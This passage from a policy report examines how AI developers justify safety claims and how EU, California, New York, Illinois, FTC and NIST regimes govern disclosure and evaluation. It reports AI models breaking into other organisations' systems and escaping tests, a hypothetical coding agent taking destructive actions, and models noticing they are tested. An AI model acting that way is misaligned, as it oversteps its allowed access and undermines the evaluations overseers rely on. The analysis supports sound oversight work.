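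Like Astra's halved flags, the "seven times" is a ratio and should be reported with the rates behind it. Simula also criticises Anthropic for adding, without explicitly telling users, a background safeguard that makes the model perform worse on advanced tasks. Outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depend on internal test systems and large computing budgets.

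The researchers found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards. They say Anthropic gives more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Simula's summary does not include a reply from Anthropic.

### Why developers publish less than they know

Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its pilot risk report because some details would directly increase the risk of misuse and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

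The first reason is strong for biology, where a full description of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model could help an attacker do the same. But it doesn't justify every omission. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can print a single example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. They also counted a criterion as met if a third party vouched for the sensitive details a developer withheld. And an attacker would learn little from knowing how many times a company ran a test or what score would have changed its conclusion.

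Commercial sensitivity is harder for outsiders to assess, because the company decides both what is sensitive and how much the public would benefit from disclosure. For the pilot report, Anthropic let METR and an internal team read the removed text and comment on whether removing it was appropriate. In August 2026, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft on misalignment, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. A model has a conflict of interest when reviewing a report on its own alignment, but this review still criticized the draft. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident when it could have described it more abstractly.

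Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. According to The Next Web, it said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. A report becomes less useful with every month of delay because new models are released, so a company has some reason to publish before it has dealt with every objection.

But disclosing incidents quickly can leave a report incomplete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It had relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could "affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481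 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so preparing evidence for an outside reader exposed an error before that reader saw it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's embedded assessments followed in November. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports that year give some idea of how much the terms of access matter.

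| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, some internal documents, and answers to questions | Could veto publication or remove text; did neither |
| August report, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication or remove text; did neither |
| August report, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could remove non-public information |

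Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they agreed to do it before the new arrangement and worked only from the report. Reviewers who work only from a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they have no independent way to discover that it left something out.

The review with the most access is METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic says that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The records needed to check this are inside the company, so an outsider could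 hardly have reached METR's view with any confidence.

Embedded evaluators can check claims that the public can't, at least when the answer is in a company's records. They can find out whether a filter was running, how many incidents a search covered, or what employees said in a survey before anyone contacted them. Access helps less with a claim such as "Threat modeling is sufficient", because company records don't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

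Readers still have to trust the evaluators, because they see a second opinion but not the evidence behind it. The terms of the November review make this easier, since they let METR disclose whether Anthropic had removed any text and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report, but as of August it had not done so.

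Timing is a problem too. The November review came out 113 days after the date the August report covered, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. Evaluators already working inside a company could begin before it finishes its report, but this would help only if they could also publish before the release.

Evaluators also need the right expertise. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report, and wrote that it lacks relevant expertise in those fields. Those sections did not account for the contractors' unfiltered conversations. To find that gap, an evaluator would have needed a list of every way people could access the models and permission to send a dangerous test request through each one.

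## What regulators require developers to claim and justify

METR can read some of Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic agreed to it. A regulator can demand evidence that a company would rather keep private, but only if the law gives it that power.

A law might require developers to publish test results, and might also require them to state and justify a conclusion, such as that the risk of a cyberattack is acceptable. Or it might only forbid them from publishing anything misleading. If the coding company only had to publish results, it could report its 3,000 clean tasks. If it also had to justify its 0.1% claim, it would have to explain why test T resembles customers' work, and it might have run the replay before promising anything.

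### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, a model falls into this group if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations to train it. The Act is vague about what these developers must do, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. In July 2025 the European Commission therefore published a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators presume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. Other developers, including Meta, which said it would not sign the Code, must show compliance in some other way.

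The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. Developers who sign the Code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers may add other criteria, such as how the model tends to behave. They must justify using the tiers to decide which risks are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might bypass.

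Developers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET thinks it matters that they choose in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance to suit a release. But the Code lets a developer revise the document that contains its tiers, provided it records how and why. A developer could therefore move a threshold shortly before a release if it was willing to explain the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

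Before releasing a model, the developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In Toulmin's terms, the developer must supply a warrant and its rebuttal conditions. The 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined listed no such conditions.

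Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide evidence along with its argument. The developer must describe how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what it assumed about the products people would build with the model. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they seldom reveal a rare failure. If an agent does damage in 0.4% of tasks, five random transcripts have only about a 2% chance of including a case.

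The Code also requires external validity, which it defines as calibrating evaluations so that their results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. The tools and scaffold should match the expected use.

Documenting a difference is much easier than measuring its effect. The coding company could have documented that test T's projects were tidier than its customers' projects without knowing that the agent did damage in 0.4% of the replayed tasks. The word "calibrated" suggests that developers need some evidence of how test results relate to real behaviour, but the Code doesn't specify how much.

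A new model needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an older reference model. To count, it must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that went on the market before the Code's publication, even if it never went through the full assessment. The developer must know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption will seldom apply to a company's strongest new model, because such a model usually scores higher than its predecessors.

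### When a justification stops holding

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of its tests. The coding agent's replay would be a good example of the last.

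If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating its report before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The duty to update a report depends on the developer noticing that something is wrong. If a company believes its safety classifiers are running on every platform but they are off on one, it has no reason to update its report until somebody finds out.

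### What the AI Office sees and the public doesn't

The AI Office receives the whole Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version that includes the justification and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

The public gets at most a summary. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish one only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but developers don't have to publish their justification. CSET criticises this because it greatly reduces public scrutiny.

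Secrecy lets a developer give the AI Office details about weapons that it could never publish, and may make it more candid about its doubts. But it also leaves few people able to catch a bad argument. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used.

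### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, access models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's information requests, so a developer can be liable for statements the public never sees.

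The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* reports that the Commission also asked what access outside evaluators had and what developers had done about the evaluators' recommendations. The answers could show whether arrangements such as embedded evaluators change anything inside a company.

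In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It has since asked for more details. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments in response.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

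The Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test, and the Act exempts research. But Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Developers who sign the Code also recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This only partly helps the Commission's case, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

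An investigation of the incidents would mainly examine whether the companies kept their models under control. It might reveal little about how strong a justification Measure 7.2 requires, which is what someone writing a Model Report most needs to know.

### California's rule on statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

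The developer has to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds and how it reviews its assessments before a release. But it doesn't have to conclude that a model's risks are acceptable or explain why its tests support that conclusion. So a report could list tests, scores and thresholds without giving any reason to think the tests would reveal a danger, which was much of Stein-Perlman's complaint in 2025.

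SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested a model for an afternoon and sincerely believed it was harmless might meet the first condition but not the second. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to collect evidence before they make a claim, even though the law doesn't require them to publish a justification.

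Suppose a large developer claims that its model tries to escape from its controls in at most 0.1% of tasks, after 3,000 tests with no escape attempts. A later replay finds a rate of 0.4%. The claim was false, but the developer could argue that it was reasonable at the time. That argument would be much weaker if the developer repeated the claim after the replay. The law doesn't set a sample size or a confidence level, so the courts will decide how much testing is reasonable.

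SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Unlike Measure 7.6, it imposes no general duty to revise a report when its argument fails. Its redaction rule is better for readers than the EU's. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

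California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk are both about very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A coding agent that deletes a customer's folder falls far below that threshold.

### Whether liability rewards silence

One objection to rules like California's is that they punish companies for making claims and so encourage them to make fewer. A cautious lawyer might delete "The risk of misuse is low" from a draft and leave the test scores, which are easier to defend. Or the lawyer might keep that sentence, which is too vague to disprove, and delete a precise claim such as "at most 0.1% of tasks".

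SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. Leaving out inconvenient evidence could also be risky. If the coding company published the results of test T without the replay, a court might consider that misleading, though this is uncertain. The good-faith exception also protects a developer that made a precise claim, tested it properly and turned out to be wrong.

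Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report while SB 53 was in force, so the law hasn't stopped every developer from publishing safety reports. Many of the report's claims were vague, but an outsider can't tell whether legal caution contributed. Comparing the wording of reports from before and after January 2026, when the law took effect, would be a better test of whether it makes claims vaguer.

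The objection is strongest where a law punishes bad claims but doesn't require developers to make good ones. The EU Code requires developers to state and justify a conclusion, which leaves them less room to stay silent, but the public doesn't see the justification. A law that required developers to publish their justification and protected them when they made reasonable mistakes would remove much of the incentive to stay vague. It would be close to the Stanford brief's proposal that developers state which claims their tests support.

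### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said that the attorney general could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit required reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

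Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

An audit can give readers a reason to trust a developer's account, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework and compared each score with the right threshold. Customers would still not know whether the thresholds were sensible or the tests resembled real use. If the coding company's framework had required only test T, the company would have passed such an audit before the replay.

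### Advertising claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The coding company's promise to its customers is more likely to come under ordinary consumer protection law. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), advertisers must have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. An advertiser that claims a particular level of support, such as "tests prove", must have at least that much.

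An advertisement claiming that an agent takes destructive actions in at most 0.1% of tasks makes an objective claim. The 3,000 clean tasks might have been a reasonable basis for that claim if the company had good grounds to think that test T resembled customers' work. After the replay, the company would have no reasonable basis for it. "The agent you'll love working with" isn't an objective claim, so it needs no tests. "Safe" is harder to classify because the answer depends on what customers would reasonably take the word to mean.

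The FTC has already applied the rule to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had used a model suited to academic writing, and independent tests found that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. The accuracy claim lacked external validity because it didn't hold for general text.

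The FTC may not judge safety reports in the same way. A system card is a technical document, and many of its readers are researchers and regulators who aren't buying anything. But developers publish system cards at the same time as products, and their marketing may repeat the cards' conclusions. The same sentence might count as an advertising claim in the marketing but not in the system card. Even if the rule applied, what counts as a reasonable basis would still depend on expert opinion, and experts disagree about how to test for misalignment.

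In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC was looking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). It is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The subpoenas don't establish that either company misled anyone.

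The rule is still useful to anyone writing a safety report. Before publishing a claim, they can ask what evidence the company already has for it and whether an expert with no stake in the release would find that evidence sufficient.

### Voluntary guidance and promises

Most official advice on how to run AI tests is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. NIST also asked which terms the field should standardise, and the answers could help developers word their claims consistently. NIST acknowledges that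 automated tests can't meet every evaluation objective.

The EU, the UK and the US are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice*, which builds on AI 800-2 and still refers readers to the January draft. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave, so much of the evidence behind the coding company's claim is outside its scope.

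Evaluators are still advised to define precisely, and in advance, what they want to measure, partly because the definition limits the claims they can later make. They are also advised to state what the definition leaves out and explain how the chosen tasks relate to real applications. The glossary treats preregistration as best practice and describes it as reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before testing begins. Drafting a conclusion at that stage makes it harder to rewrite the claim later to fit the score.

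If a model's output refers to being tested, the network recommends that evaluators report this with the results and discuss how it affects the validity of those results. It doesn't recommend a procedure for adjusting the claim, such as TRACE's replay.

The guidance also warns against tuning prompts and settings on the questions used for the final score. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final test as a starting point, but says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. If the coding company split its 3,000 tasks this way, it would have only 600 to 900 for the final test. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.50% to 0.33%, well above 0.1%. The company should therefore decide how many final tasks its claim requires and write extra ones for tuning.

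Developers have also made voluntary commitments to the US government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the following 31 January. The companies may choose their auditors before those standards are settled. Good internal controls could prevent a company from forgetting to switch on a filter, but an auditor who checks only the controls won't establish whether a safety claim follows from the tests.

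### The regimes compared

| Regime | Test results | A stated claim | A justification | Statements that don't mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Yes, with sample outputs | Yes, that the risks are acceptable | Yes, with the conditions under which it would fail | The Act allows fines for misleading replies to information requests |
| EU Code, public summary | A high-level description, where necessary | Not expressly | No | No separate rule in the Code |
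| California's SB 53 | Published summaries | No | No, only a description of the developer's approach | Yes, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act | Main public duty is a safety framework | No general duty to claim that a model is safe | No general duty to justify such a claim | The attorney general can sue over false statements |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California, with annual audits from 2028 | Similar to California | Depends on what the audits cover | Similar to California |
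| FTC's substantiation rule | No duty to publish any | No | A reasonable basis before making an objective advertising claim | Yes |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Voluntary guidance on analysis and reporting | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| International network's guidance | Voluntary guidance on running tests | Advises defining what the test measures, which limits later claims | Advises justifying the choice of test; excludes interpretation of results | No duty |
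| White House commitments | None reported | None reported | None reported; companies promise outside auditors | None reported |
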